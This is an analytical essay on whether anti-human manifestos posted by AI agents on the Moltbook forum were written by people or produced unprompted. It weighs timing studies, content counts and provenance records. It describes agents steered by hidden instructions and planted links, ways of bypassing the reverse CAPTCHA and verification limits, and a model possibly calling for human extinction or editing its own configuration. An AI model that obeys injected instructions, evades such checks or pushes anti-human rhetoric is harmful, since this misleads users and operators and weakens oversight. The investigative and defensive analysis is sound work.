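Lewis agrees with Li that regular posting is a meaningful sign of automation across the site, and adds that it can be conclusive, since a person is unlikely to post exactly on the half-hour, day and night, for a week. Lewis treats irregular posting only as evidence of human control, because it has many possible causes.

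Even perfectly regular posting shows only that a timer was at work. Li argues that a person would need sustained effort to keep up four-hour intervals over dozens of posts. A scheduled job makes this almost effortless, because it can publish texts that someone wrote in advance. Li concedes elsewhere in the study that operators could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling their prompts.

Some of the accounts that Li calls autonomous were probably simple scripts. They published a median of 11.3 posts a day, or about one every two hours, which is about twice the pace that Moltbook's four-hour instruction would produce. Regular accounts predominated in one topic cluster about "CLAW Mint". According to *MoltNet*, posts that create tokens on Moltbook carry a fixed block of machine-readable code. A program can send such posts on a timer without a language model.

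Very short gaps are another sign of automation, but Li's calculation excludes comments and ignores gaps of under one second between posts, on the grounds that these are duplicate submissions. Lewis examined the short gaps in a separate archive of 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments. The agent eudaemon_0, which claimed the post that Karpathy shared, wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, and 19% of the gaps between them were shorter than a second. Two of its comments, of 704 and 763 characters, appeared less than a thousandth of a second apart.

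Such patterns rule out a person typing each comment into the site as it appears. Lewis considers them proof that no human is puppeteering an account, but a single instruction to reply to everyone can set off hundreds of comments, and a program can send stored texts all at once. The timing makes it very likely that eudaemon_0 was heavily automated, but it doesn't show whether the owner suggested the subject of the famous post.

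### Why the share of anti-human posts fell

Li's case for human seeding depends mostly on the drop in anti-human posts after the restart. Moltbook had reset every agent's API key, and Li reasons that people therefore had to set up their prompting again. On this reasoning, a theme that depended on people would fade, while one that agents produced by themselves would last.

| Theme | Share before | Share after | Fall |
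|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-human | 0.43% | 0.06% | 7.22-fold |
| "My human" | 17.2% | 4.4% | 3.93-fold |
| Crustafarianism | 0.51% | 0.18% | 2.88-fold |
| Consciousness | 10.2% | 4.0% | 2.53-fold |
| Cryptocurrency | Not given | Not given | 2.48-fold |
| Secret languages | 0.75% | 0.48% | 1.55-fold |

All six themes became less common, which suggests a cause that affected the whole site. The phrase "my human" fell almost fourfold, which Li attributes to the shutdown temporarily disrupting the site's automated suggestions. Li does not treat the fall as a sign of human prompting. If a phrase that agents picked up from Moltbook can fall that far, a large fall alone is not evidence that people were behind a theme.

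A flood of other posts would have the same effect. If 4 posts in 1,000 are hostile and someone adds 1,000 advertisements for a token, the hostile share falls by half even though the number of hostile posts stays the same. Something like this happened on Moltbook. On 9 February alone, according to *MoltNet*, accounts published 356,389 posts for creating or trading tokens, 96% of that day's total.

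That is more than all the posts in Li's dataset, which runs to 10 February and which Li describes as complete. It is unclear how much of the flood the dataset includes, but it evidently contains some promotional material. Among posts that did not follow the site's suggestions, the promotional share rose from 21.8% in the first version to 52.5% in the second.

The theme's novelty may also have worn off. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed the site until October and found a burst of activity at the launch, then a long decline. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 and later fell to less than a tenth of that. They measured overall activity rather than particular topics, so their data make fading interest plausible but don't show that it affected the manifestos.

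Li's two versions provide a rough test of these explanations. The anti-human share after the restart was 0.14% up to 5 February, but 0.06% with the next five days included, so the share in those added days must have been even lower. If the theme had faded because operators hadn't yet installed their new keys, it should have recovered as they came back. The continued fall better fits a passing fad or dilution by other posts. But it may have been people who tired of the fad, in which case they could have prompted the posts.

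The method may not work well for the secret-language posts. They fell least, and Li treats a theme's persistence as a sign that it could spread without human effort. But Stewart had linked two of the best-known posts about private communication to people marketing messaging apps. Owners with something to sell have a good reason to reconnect their agents quickly, and Li reports that promotional accounts were the fastest to return. The size of the fall may therefore reflect how keen the operators were to come back more than whether they had been involved in the posts.

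### The shutdown as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, an outside event takes the place of a researcher's intervention by affecting two groups differently. Li treats the shutdown as a natural experiment in which the two groups are autonomous agents and human-influenced agents. The comparison requires knowing when the site was down and which group each account belonged to, and there are problems with both.

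Li says the shutdown began at about 17:35 UTC on 31 January and ended at about 13:25 on 3 February, and calls this a gap of 44 hours, but the two times are almost 68 hours apart. The start date is most likely wrong, because Li's introduction gives 1 February as the day the site went offline, and 17:35 on that day would make the gap 44 hours. The study uses the 31 January time as its cut-off for posts "before" the shutdown, so if the date is wrong, the comparison leaves out about a day of ordinary posting.

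Neither version of the shutdown fits the other records. Wiz reported the database hole to Moltbook at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, four and a half hours after the earlier of the two possible starting times. Cybercassi's "NUCLEAR WAR" went up at 23:09 on 2 February, about 14 hours before the supposed restart. Lewis quotes another agent's post from 2 February, and Li's own data include 101 comments that four spam accounts made that day. The site may have been down for part of this period, but not for all of it.

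Li also gives two incompatible accounts of who came back first. In one passage, Li says human-influenced agents led the return, because 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. In another, Li reports that 47.9% of accounts active from 3 to 6 February were autonomous, and says heartbeat agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before the human operators.

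Both figures could be right, since six hours is much shorter than four days, but the explanations can't both be. Elsewhere Li states that autonomous agents also had to wait for their operators to notice the outage and log them in again. This account is more likely because the site had reset every key. An agent with a hostile SOUL.md or an entirely unprompted agent would have needed a person's help to return, just like an agent whose owner dictated every post. The order in which agents returned would then reflect which operators were paying attention.

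Li also compares the 87.7% with an outdated figure, the first version's 36.9% of accounts overall. In the second version, 54.8% of classified accounts have irregular timing, so the early returners stand out much less.

A more serious problem is that the shutdown itself makes accounts look irregular. An agent that posts every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after it, could have eighteen gaps of 4 hours and one of 68 hours, which gives a CoV of about 1.9. With a 44-hour shutdown, the CoV is still about 1.5. Li's method would class this agent as human-influenced unless the long gap was removed first. Li describes filtering out gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown gap.

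The shutdown left a gap in the record of any account that posted both before it and in the first six hours afterwards, but not in the records of accounts that never came back or that joined later. The early returners could therefore have looked more irregular than everyone else even if all of them had been running on timers. This may not explain all of the 87.7%, but it means the figure can't be used to validate the classes.

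### The case for the method and later evidence

Li's basic idea of using posting times is sound. They are available for every account, don't depend on anyone's honesty, and avoid the need to guess from style. A long and strictly regular record is good evidence that an operator was not prompting each post by hand. The second version sensibly corrected the method by leaving out comments and requiring more posts per account.

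Li acknowledges many of the study's limits. Li had no posts of known origin to check the classes against. Li collected 11.6% of the site's comments, favoring busy threads, and could not classify accounts with fewer than five posts. The content scores came from a single language model. Li worked "under extreme time pressure", relied heavily on AI tools to do the analysis and write code, and warned that errors might remain. The code is public, so others can check it for errors.

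Posting times also support the broader claim that people influenced activity on the site. *Agents in the Wild* reports that posting peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. Brach and colleagues cite this finding and conclude that human operators often triggered the posts. That is plausible, but agents running on laptops that their owners switch on at nine and off at six would produce the same pattern without prompting. De Marzo and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the agents' autonomy "cannot be fully verified", but they think there were too many posts for people to have controlled each interaction. Both views are about the site as a whole and may not hold for a few dozen manifestos.

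None of these later studies repeats Li's calculation on a fuller archive. A fairer test would class accounts only by what they posted before the shutdown, leave out the outage, and identify hostile posts by reading them. It would also need agents whose instructions are on record, and the thirteen scheduled agents that Wilson and colleagues ran on Moltbook would be a useful start. If those agents had CoVs near 0.9, the posting times of the first account to match Li's anti-human keywords would look ordinary for a scheduled agent.

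## How many anti-human posts there were and how many passed the checks

By most counts, posts hostile to humanity were rare on Moltbook. *Agents in the Wild* covers 137,485 posts from the site's first nine days and labels 646 of them (0.47%) anti-human. It labels 13,644 (9.92%) pro-human, about 21 times as many. Another study classed 18.28% of posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, but most of those had nothing to do with wanting humanity to disappear. None of these figures shows who wrote the posts.

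### What the studies counted

*Agents in the Wild* used keyword searches to find the friendly and hostile posts. Such searches cannot distinguish a hostile post from one that quotes or mocks hostility, and the study warns that its keywords may count too many posts or too few. Cybercassi's "NUCLEAR WAR" is hard even for a careful reader to label, because its first half argues against human extinction. The study treats it as an anti-human manifesto in one passage but lists it in a table as social engineering (an attempt to talk agents into unsafe behaviour).

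The study also searched separately for seven kinds of attack, including anti-human rhetoric. Three of the other kinds made up 97.1% of the 15,915 matches, so at most about 460 could be anti-human rhetoric, even though this search included comments. The study calls anti-human content "marginal and often satirical" but gives no count of the satire.

The ratio of 21 to 1 is weak evidence of how models regard people, because OpenClaw's default SOUL.md and Moltbook's suggested topics encouraged friendly posts. The study presents the ratio as "agent sentiment" on the assumption that humans could not post directly. Reece Rogers had already shown in a test for Wired that they could.

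The share of anti-human posts also depends on whether one account's repeated slogan counts. In the forum's first days, the share was less than 1% without the slogan and more than 10% with it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, collected 44,411 posts published before 1 February. An account called Hackerclaw had written 4,535 of them, a tenth of the total, all close variations of "AI Agents United – No more humans". That is seven times the number of anti-human posts that *Agents in the Wild* found over a longer period. Either that study's keywords missed the slogan or its archive lacked most of Hackerclaw's posts.

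Hackerclaw is probably also the source of the 118 identical posts in Li's data, which carried the same slogan. Moltbook may have deleted the rest before Li collected the data. The account posted every few seconds, so a program was sending the posts. thehackerman also used hidden instructions to tell other agents to follow Hackerclaw. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Michael Riegler, one of the two researchers behind the archive, says thehackerman and another manipulative account "were instructed to have this behaviour". He is probably right, but the archive doesn't contain the instructions people gave their agents, and an OpenClaw agent can write and run a posting script by itself.

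Jiang and colleagues sorted posts into five levels: safe, edgy, toxic, manipulative and malicious. They included anti-human rhetoric in the manipulative level, along with flattery, appeals to fear and demands for obedience, and did not measure it separately. Their example of a manipulative post is an advertisement for a token-based religion, which promises that "When Skynet rises, holders shall be spared." Their example of a toxic post mocks another agent, KingMolt, for begging for upvotes.

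Two researchers labelled 381 posts by hand, and a language model then labelled the whole collection. The model's labels matched the researchers' on 91.86% of the hand-labelled posts. But if 0.47% of posts were anti-human, a sample of 381 would contain only about two of them, so this match is little evidence of how well the model recognised anti-human posts.

Of the 4,634 toxic posts in the dataset, 3,987 went up in the hour from 16:00 UTC on 31 January. Excluding that hour lowers the toxic share of all posts from 10.4% to about 1.8%. Jiang and colleagues compare the surge to people losing their judgment in a crowd, and suggest that Shipyard's "We Did Not Come Here to Obey", posted 47 minutes before that hour began, may have contributed. A script is a simpler explanation. About 7,500 posts appeared in that hour, enough to include all of Hackerclaw's, although the study does not give the times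 of those posts.

The 18.28% figure comes from *When Agents Talk*, by the company 10a Labs. A language model sorted 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February and classed 8,453 (3.7%) as toxic, 29,449 (12.88%) as manipulative and 3,378 (1.48%) as malicious. It marked a few hundred more as harmful without giving them a specific label. The manipulative class again includes anti-human rhetoric, among other things. 10a Labs warns that this class may include too many posts, and its reviewers disagreed with the model more about this class than about any other.

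The same three levels add up to a similar share, 18.58%, in Jiang and colleagues' data, but this is mostly a coincidence. Toxic posts make up more than half of the harmful posts in their data, but only a fifth in *When Agents Talk*, where 70% are manipulative.

Measures of tone are no better as a substitute. Riegler and Gautam scored 66.6% of posts as positive, while Brach and colleagues scored 66.6% as neutral and found that anger was the strongest emotion in just 63 posts. But a calm argument that humanity is obsolete, like Shellraiser's "The Inevitability Principle", may not register as angry.

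| Study | Posts | Closest label to "anti-human" | How the study applied it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agents in the Wild* | 137,485 (28 January to 5 February) | Anti-human | Keyword search | 0.47% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,376 labelled (up to 31 January) | Manipulative, of which anti-human is one kind | Language model, tested on 381 posts | 6.71% |
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 (28 January to 13 February) | Manipulative, of which anti-human is one kind | Language model, with a review of about 400 posts | 12.88% |
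| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 (28 to 31 January) | Anti-human manifestos | Selection by the researchers | Four examples, no rate |
| Brach and colleagues | About 232,000 (27 January to 7 February) | Anger as the strongest emotion | Emotion classifier | 0.03% |

These results cannot be added together or substituted for one another. All five datasets cover the last days of January and contain many of the same posts. The 18% total includes insults between agents, token promotions and attempts to steal passwords, so it is not the share of Moltbook's posts that were hostile to humans. That share could even be higher than the manipulative share, because *When Agents Talk* put any post with several problems in the most severe class that applied. A manifesto that also contained a scam would therefore count as malicious.

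The closest figure to a direct count of manifestos is the "7+" in Riegler and Gautam's table of risks, but it also includes offensive usernames.

It is also hard to judge whether 0.47% is high without a similar count from a human forum. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how accounts on Moltbook wrote about AI identity, calls the lack of such a comparison its most important gap. It adds that its findings apply to text that reads as agent-like, not to "human-vs-machine producers". *When Agents Talk* likewise states that its findings don't depend on who was posting. That is reasonable for a security study, since a password-stealing post is dangerous whoever wrote it, but it means the study can't help establish who wrote the posts.

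### What became of the viral posts

The posts people argued about are a tiny part of these totals. The table lists the best-known ones and counts Hackerclaw's flood of posts as a single entry. A post counts as tied to a person or a commercial interest if there is evidence that its account was selling something or belonged to someone with something to sell. It counts as unprompted only if records show that nobody asked for it and no persona called for it.

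| Kind | Post | Tied to a person or commercial interest | Not found on the site | Undecided | Shown to be unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE (evil) | | | Yes | |
| Extinction | The Silicon Zoo (evil) | | | Yes | |
| Extinction | "Waiting for permission to end everything" | | | Yes; account not named | |
| Extinction | "No more humans" (Hackerclaw) | | | Yes; automated, operator unknown | |
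| Supremacy | NUCLEAR WAR (Cybercassi) | | | Yes | |
| Supremacy | A Message from Shellraiser | Account's own token | | | |
| Supremacy | I Am KingMolt | Account's own token | | | |
| Supremacy | We Did Not Come Here to Obey (Shipyard) | Token advertised in the post | | | |
| Private channel | Why agents write to each other in English | Owner marketing a messaging app | | | |
| Private channel | Call for encrypted private spaces (eudaemon_0) | Owner's messaging app | | | |
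| Private channel | A language "without human oversight" | | No original found | | |

Three of the eight extinction and supremacy entries are tied to a commercial interest, and the other five are undecided. Two of the three private-channel posts are tied to owners with messaging apps, and the third has no known original. Nobody has shown that any of the eleven was unprompted.

None of the four entries that call for extinction has failed a check, mainly because investigators had no owner or product to look into. Six of the eleven entries have a commercial link or no original. Three of those are the private-channel posts that Harlan Stewart investigated (Fortune and others reported his findings), and the other three promote tokens. It is therefore accurate to say that most of the viral posts failed a check, but misleading because it mixes the two groups.

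The commercial links also vary in strength. An identifiable person is behind eudaemon_0, but the people who ran Shellraiser, KingMolt and Shipyard are unknown, and the only evidence of a commercial link for those three is that each account was promoting a token.

The manifesto by "evil" is in the table because of its press coverage, and its popularity on the forum has become harder to judge. A copy of the site's top posts saved around 4 February shows it with 112,194 upvotes, but *Agents in the Wild* gives it a score of 190. That score was probably recorded later, because the number of comments had risen from 2,306 to 2,966. CircuitDreamer's report of the voting flaw apparently fell in the same way, from 680,442 upvotes to a score of 522. The most likely explanation is that Moltbook removed inflated votes from some posts. If so, most of the manifesto's votes were fake, but any clean-up was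 incomplete, since "NUCLEAR WAR" kept a score of 730,718.

*Agents in the Wild* also reports that 17% of the replies to the manifesto treated it as a legitimate philosophical position. Elsewhere, the study gives 17.0% as the rate for replies to all attack posts, so the figure may not be specific to the manifesto.

The table leaves out the popular posts that urged agents to break free of human control, because they don't call for harming or ruling people. There is better evidence that these posts came from a common source than there is for most of the posts in the table. *Agents in the Wild* names EnronEnjoyer as the account that posted "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains". Li found that EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone together wrote 32.4% of all the comments collected up to 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically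 12 seconds apart.

Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts. But Li also found the comments' wording unusually varied, which could mean several operators or one operator using many different prompts. Given the scale of the coordination, people very likely organised the campaign. A model probably still wrote much of the text, since one person couldn't type tens of thousands of varied comments in a few days.

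Confessions could still settle some of the undecided entries. Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it's worrying experts* reports that people have said that they, rather than their bots, wrote some of the most alarming posts. Such a claim counts in the table only if a draft, log or other record supports it. This rule is needed because some claims may be satire, as Peter Girnus's probably was.

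### Figures that answer a different question

Li found that none of six viral phenomena began with a clearly autonomous account. Each phenomenon is a theme that covers many posts, and the finding doesn't extend to viral posts in general. The consciousness theme alone contains 14,783 posts and comments, but Li examined the timing of only the first account to raise it. Whether or not a person wrote that first post, any number of the later ones could have been unprompted, and thousands could have been human-written imitations.

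The finding that 15.3% of accounts were autonomous covers only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. The other 46,094, or 82% of the total, are unclassified. Dividing Li's numbers by all 55,932 accounts gives much smaller shares.

| Li's classification | Accounts | Share of the 9,838 classified | Share of all 55,932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous (regular timing) | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
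| Human-influenced (irregular timing) | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Too few posts to classify | 46,094 | | 82.4% |

The last two rows, which cover the unclassified accounts, make up about 88% of all accounts, so the 2.7% and 9.6% are not estimates of how many agents were autonomous and how many had human help. The unclassified accounts may also differ from the rest. They would include an account that someone created to post two manifestos and then abandoned, as well as an ordinary assistant that rarely had anything to post.

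This distinction is easy to miss. Li's abstract gives the 15.3% as a share of "active agents", and *When Agents Talk* cites Li as estimating that a majority of active accounts may involve human influence. That majority is only of the accounts Li classified, which are fewer than one in five of those Li counted. News coverage was sometimes more careful. For example, Desmarais (2026), in *AI or human?*, wrote that the site "may not be entirely free of human influence", which Li's data easily support.

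None of these percentages is a share of posts, either. The accounts that Li calls autonomous published a median of 11.3 posts a day, against 5.0 for the human-influenced ones, so their share of posts is probably larger than their share of accounts. Even a reliable site-wide share would be weak evidence of who wrote the manifestos, because people picked those out for being extraordinary.

### Was the hostility staged, or is its origin ambiguous?

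Li argues that the anti-human manifestos, along with the claims of consciousness and the religions, "were likely human performances staged through AI intermediaries". Some of the evidence for staging is good. Three of the supremacy posts came from accounts with tokens to promote, somebody inflated votes on a large scale, and a handful of accounts posted much of the site's most aggressive material. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites research that traced most of the site's prompt injection (text containing hidden commands for agents) to a single malicious actor.

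This kind of concentration is easier to explain by a few determined people than by a mood spreading among thousands of agents. But it is much weaker evidence about who wrote any single post. The manifesto by "evil", for example, promotes nothing, and writing its 200 words didn't require a campaign.

With so many posts, it is also plausible that models wrote a few manifestos unprompted, even if they very rarely do so. Suppose a model with harmless instructions called for human extinction once in every 10,000 posts. The 137,485 posts in *Agents in the Wild* would then include about 14 such calls, more than the table's extinction and supremacy entries combined. Readers looking for the most frightening screenshots would find those 14 and ignore the rest. The rate here is invented, and the real one could be far lower.

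According to Platformer, Scott Alexander noted that Claude has a documented tendency to drift into discussions of consciousness when it talks to copies of itself. This makes Li's conclusion that humans seeded the posts less convincing for the ones about consciousness. Alexander did not describe a similar drift towards wanting people dead, so that explanation remains more convincing for the posts about extinction.

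The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how hostile material spreads online, was more cautious. According to Li, it examined about 47,000 posts from the forum's first days and found that people could influence posts in several ways that the site's design could not prevent. It judged that telling human-written from AI-generated content was "fundamentally ambiguous". Li objects that the institute treated this ambiguity as a conclusion rather than a problem to solve, and offers the timing method as the solution.

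Given the weaknesses of the timing method, the institute's assessment describes the five undecided entries better than Li's does. But the word "fundamentally" goes too far if it means that nobody could ever know, because operators' computers may hold records that would settle a post's origin. Some cases are also less ambiguous than others. Few people would believe that Shellraiser's campaign ran without human direction.

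Harlan Stewart, quoted in Fortune (2026), expected the site to contain a mix of human writing, AI writing and the "middle thing" between them. If he is right, any single answer to who wrote the viral posts will be wrong about some of them.

### Why the empty column does not prove human authorship

The last column of the table of viral posts is empty because the checks investigators used could not fill it. Tracing an owner, finding a product or noticing a token can reveal human involvement but can't rule it out. Ruling it out would require the agent's instructions and session records, which nobody has published for any of the eleven posts. The column would be empty even if every undecided post had been unprompted, so it is not evidence that a person was behind each one.

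Nobody has produced a draft, a log or a credible confession showing that a person typed any of the eight extinction and supremacy entries, either. The lack of proof that machines wrote them doesn't prove that people wrote all eight, because the same reasoning would also prove that machines did.

Even a complete investigation of eight hostile posts would leave considerable doubt about the rest. Suppose someone had picked eight at random, obtained full records, and found that a person had requested or written every one. If 31% of all hostile posts were unprompted, there would still be about a 5% chance of this result (0.69 to the eighth power), so by the usual statistical standard it would rule out only unprompted shares above roughly a third. The eight posts in the table are not a random sample, and no one has obtained full records for any of them. *Agents in the Wild* counted 646 anti-human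 posts, about eighty for each one in the table, and most never attracted enough attention for anyone to ask who wrote them.

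## Later identity checks and what would prove authorship

Moltbook tightened its checks after the first week, but too late to help with the disputed posts. The most discussed change was a puzzle that agents must solve before a post appears. It arrived in February 2026, after every viral anti-human post whose date is known. The forum also began to count agents with a verified owner, and Meta, which bought Moltbook in March, rewrote the forum's terms. These measures make it harder to post with a simple script and easier to hold an owner responsible, but they don't record where a post's words came from.

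### The reverse CAPTCHA

An ordinary CAPTCHA is a test that people should pass and programs should fail. Moltbook's version is meant to do the opposite. The thirteen agents that Wilson and colleagues ran on the forum in the spring had to pass it every time they posted or commented, and their instructions spell out the procedure:

1. The agent sends its text with its API key, as before. Moltbook holds the text back and replies with a code and a puzzle.
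2. The puzzle is an arithmetic problem in words, broken up by stray symbols. An invented example in the site's lobster theme would be "A lob^ster cr]awls twen-ty me/ters, th[en fi^ve mo-re. How f/ar in a]ll?"
3. The agent removes the symbols, finds the two numbers and the operation, and works out the answer to two decimal places, here 25.00.
4. The agent returns the answer with the code within five minutes. If the answer is right, the post becomes visible. If it is wrong or late, the post stays hidden, and ten failures lead to a suspension.

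A language model solves such a puzzle in seconds. A person who wants to post their own text can send it to Moltbook, paste the puzzle that comes back into a chatbot, and return the chatbot's answer. A short script can automate these steps. The puzzle arrives only after the text is finished, and its answer doesn't depend on what the text says, so Moltbook can't tell whether the solver and the writer are the same. *No Agent's Land*, a study of hostile content on the forum, also points out that people can get past the puzzle with a model or by hand.

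A person could realistically solve Moltbook's puzzle by hand within the five-minute limit. *aCAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the least time a person needs for a text puzzle by adding reading time at 238 words a minute, at least 0.35 seconds to decide, and typing time at 40 words a minute. A 45-word puzzle with a one-word answer would take about 13 seconds. Untangling the symbols takes longer, but almost five minutes remain. At the same reading speed, a puzzle would have to be about 1,200 words long for reading alone to use up the time limit.

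Xu and colleagues propose a stricter test. The agent receives a dense technical story and a question about it, and must send the answer over the web before a short deadline. The stories in the next two rounds refer back to earlier ones, so the agent must also remember what it read. Simple scripts can't interpret the stories, and unaided people read too slowly to meet the deadline. The designers acknowledge that the test can't exclude a person whose tools are good enough to pass it. Such a person could let an agent take the test and then tell it what to post.

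An operator who already has an agent doesn't need to cheat on the puzzle. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* describes an investigation by two researchers at the security company Zenity Labs, who noted that anyone running OpenClaw can order an agent to publish an article word for word. The agent would then solve the puzzle itself and publish a human-written post.

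The puzzle makes crude spam harder. Hackerclaw would have needed a correct answer for each of the 4,535 times it posted its slogan, but a program that calls a cheap model could still supply those answers.

### The "human-verified" label

On 6 June 2026, Moltbook claimed 2,895,874 registered agents and called 206,839 of them, or 7.1%, "human-verified". The verified count had changed little since April, when Wilson and colleagues put it at more than 200,000. "Human-verified" means that a human owner has vouched for the account, and vouching still requires an account on X. It doesn't mean that a person writes the agent's posts or checks them.

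The October revision of the study by De Marzo and colleagues covers about 185,000 active agents, roughly 6% of the number registered in June. Together they wrote over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. The number of verified agents is similar, but they may not be the same accounts.

The "human-verified" label can also be abused. The Zenity researchers set up several accounts for their own experiment and, according to The Decoder, found the limit of one agent per person trivial to bypass. Wilson and colleagues mention online reports of agents creating other agents, which then passed verification themselves. If those reports are right, a "human-verified" agent may have an owner who doesn't know it exists.

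Even with an accurate label, an investigator would only know whom to ask, because an account with a verified owner can publish any kind of post, from one a person typed to one an agent wrote unprompted.

### Meta's purchase and the new terms

Meta announced its purchase of Moltbook on 10 March 2026, and the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, were due to join Meta Superintelligence Labs six days later. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* quotes a Meta spokesperson who praised the forum's way of connecting agents "through an always-on directory". Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* quotes, from Axios, an internal message in which the Meta executive Vishal Shah described "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". Both statements are about whom an agent represents, not who writes its posts.

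Moltbook's terms of service changed within days. Shapiro's *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that the site previously had five short rules, which held agents responsible for their posts and expected people to monitor them. The new terms make each user "solely responsible for your AI agents and any actions or omissions" of those agents. AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules* quotes the terms as saying this applies "whether they act autonomously or otherwise". Users must also be at least 13, according to Digital Today.

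Under these terms, the owner is responsible for a manifesto whether they wrote it or their agent posted it without their knowledge, so Meta doesn't need to find out which happened. None of the reported changes requires owners to keep logs, disclose an agent's instructions or mark text they wrote themselves. The terms may even discourage owners from admitting they wrote a post, because they would be accepting responsibility for it.

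Moltbook reportedly cancelled every API key again in March and required owners to accept the terms and verify themselves to get a new one. That would lock out anyone still holding an old key, but it can't reveal who used one in January.

### The records that would settle one post

The most important record is the full prompt, which is everything the model received before it wrote the post. SOUL.md is only one part of it. Wilson and colleagues ran agents that each had eight configuration files, including AGENTS.md for operating rules, USER.md and MEMORY.md, and an instruction to write about human extinction could be in any of them. The prompt also includes the operator's recent messages, Moltbook's instructions and the posts the agent had just read.

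Investigators would also need earlier versions of these files, because a model can edit its own SOUL.md. The default version of that file includes an instruction to tell the user about any change. If the model added a hostile line, the operator's chat history may therefore contain a message about it. If there is no such message, that would be weak evidence that the operator wrote the line, since models don't always follow instructions.

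The company that runs the model may also have kept a record of the text it returned and when. If that text matches the post, a model output those words, but it may only have repeated what the operator dictated. Investigators would have to compare the output with the prompt to rule that out. If the operator ran the model on their own computer, no outside provider would have a record.

The agent's action log connects its output to the forum. A complete log would show whether a timer or a chat message started the session, which command the agent ran, and how Moltbook replied. OpenClaw's summaries of older material may omit the relevant request. Since the puzzle was introduced, logs can also include posts that never appeared publicly because the agent answered it incorrectly.

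The operator can alter any of the files on their own computer. A digital signature made when the post was sent would let others detect later changes. Without one, investigators would have to check the operator's files against times and texts held by the provider and Moltbook.

### What the records could show about the manifesto

The table covers a hypothetical case in which every record from the night of the "total purge" manifesto, posted at 23:42 UTC, has survived and each one is evidence against human control.

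| Record | Supposed finding | What it would rule out | What would still be possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's output | The manifesto's text, produced shortly before 23:42 | A person writing and posting it without a model | Dictation and every kind of model-worded post |
| Operator's messages in the prompt | No text to copy and no request for such a post | Human-written and human-prompted | Persona-driven, site-suggested, unprompted |
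| SOUL.md and the other files, with their history | Nothing hostile, and no order to provoke | Persona-driven | Site-suggested, unprompted |
| Moltbook's instructions and the posts the agent had read | No suggested topic, hidden command or manifesto to imitate | Site-suggested, or copied from other agents | Unprompted |
| Action log | A heartbeat started the session, and the agent sent the post | An outsider with a stolen key, or a person pasting in a model's text | Any post the agent made at a heartbeat |
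| Signature covering the prompt, output and post | Valid | Later changes to the signed records | A human influence outside those records |

If the operator's last message before 23:42 was "Write a manifesto about wiping out humanity", that would be enough to establish that a human prompted the post, whatever SOUL.md contained.

The fourth row would be the hardest to satisfy. An agent that had loaded Moltbook's instructions would have had the site's suggested topics in its prompt, but that alone wouldn't show they caused the manifesto. Investigators could test this by giving the same model the same prompt many times, with and without the suggestions. If the model called for extinction in 30 of 300 runs with them and 3 of 300 without them (invented numbers), the suggestions clearly mattered. If the rates were equal, the idea more likely came from the model or something else in the prompt. Investigators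 would need the complete prompt, and the provider would have to still offer the model.

An operator could also hide a request among the posts the agent reads, by using a second account to publish a text that invites manifestos. The operator could then truthfully say that they never asked the agent for anything. The Zenity experiment suggests that this could work. The researchers planted links in forum posts, and The Decoder reports that more than 1,000 agent endpoints visited the linked site within a week. Stories that ended in an open question drew the most interaction, while agents largely ignored crude commands. So to be confident that the manifesto was unprompted, investigators would also need to know who controlled the accounts whose posts "evil" had just read.

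### Who might still have the records

The operator of "evil" is most likely to have the prompt, the files and the action log, if the agent's folder still exists. A model provider may have had both the input and the output, but providers usually delete this data after a limited time, and nobody has established which company's model the account used, or whether it used one. A provider that still had the data could search it for sentences from the manifesto, which is public.

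Meta now controls whatever records Moltbook kept. The saved copy of the top posts includes the account's internal number, so Meta could probably find the owner's X account quickly if those records survive. Server logs might add a network address, but they would be less useful for telling an agent from a person who had copied the agents' posting command. X may also still have the post with the owner's verification code.

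Knowing an owner's name would help a lot, but investigators would still have to check every row of the table. Only the operator or the provider could supply the most important evidence.

### Signed posts

Some companies want agents to sign what they send. Web Bot Auth, a draft protocol that Xu and colleagues discuss, lets an agent attach a cryptographic signature to each web request. StrongDM's *AI Agent Identity Directory* offers a public register of the keys needed to check these signatures.

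The operator creates two linked keys. The private key stays with the agent, and the operator uploads the public key to the directory. When the agent posts, its software computes a short fingerprint of the request and signs it with the private key. Moltbook could look up the public key and check the signature. If it published the signature beside the post, readers could check it too. Changing a single letter of the signed text makes the check fail. This protects the post only if the signature covers its text, and the standard behind Web Bot Auth lets senders sign only parts of a request, such as the address of the website.

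If Moltbook posts had been signed in January, someone with a stolen API key could not have produced a valid signature without also stealing the private key. Readers could also have seen that the notice that replaced Shellraiser's message did not come from Shellraiser.

These identity checks would not have settled who wrote the manifesto. The operator controls the computer that holds the private key, and can sign text typed by a person as easily as text generated by an agent. Xu and colleagues make the general point that a person, a script and an agent with the same credential are indistinguishable. Few agents seem to use the register. StrongDM listed two registered agents and one active key.

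A signature from the model provider would be stronger evidence. The provider could sign a timestamped receipt containing fingerprints of the prompt and the output, and return it to the agent. The operator could publish the receipt with the post and keep the prompt private. In a dispute, the operator would reveal the prompt, and anyone could check that it matched the fingerprint. An operator who had requested the manifesto could not then substitute a harmless prompt for the real one.

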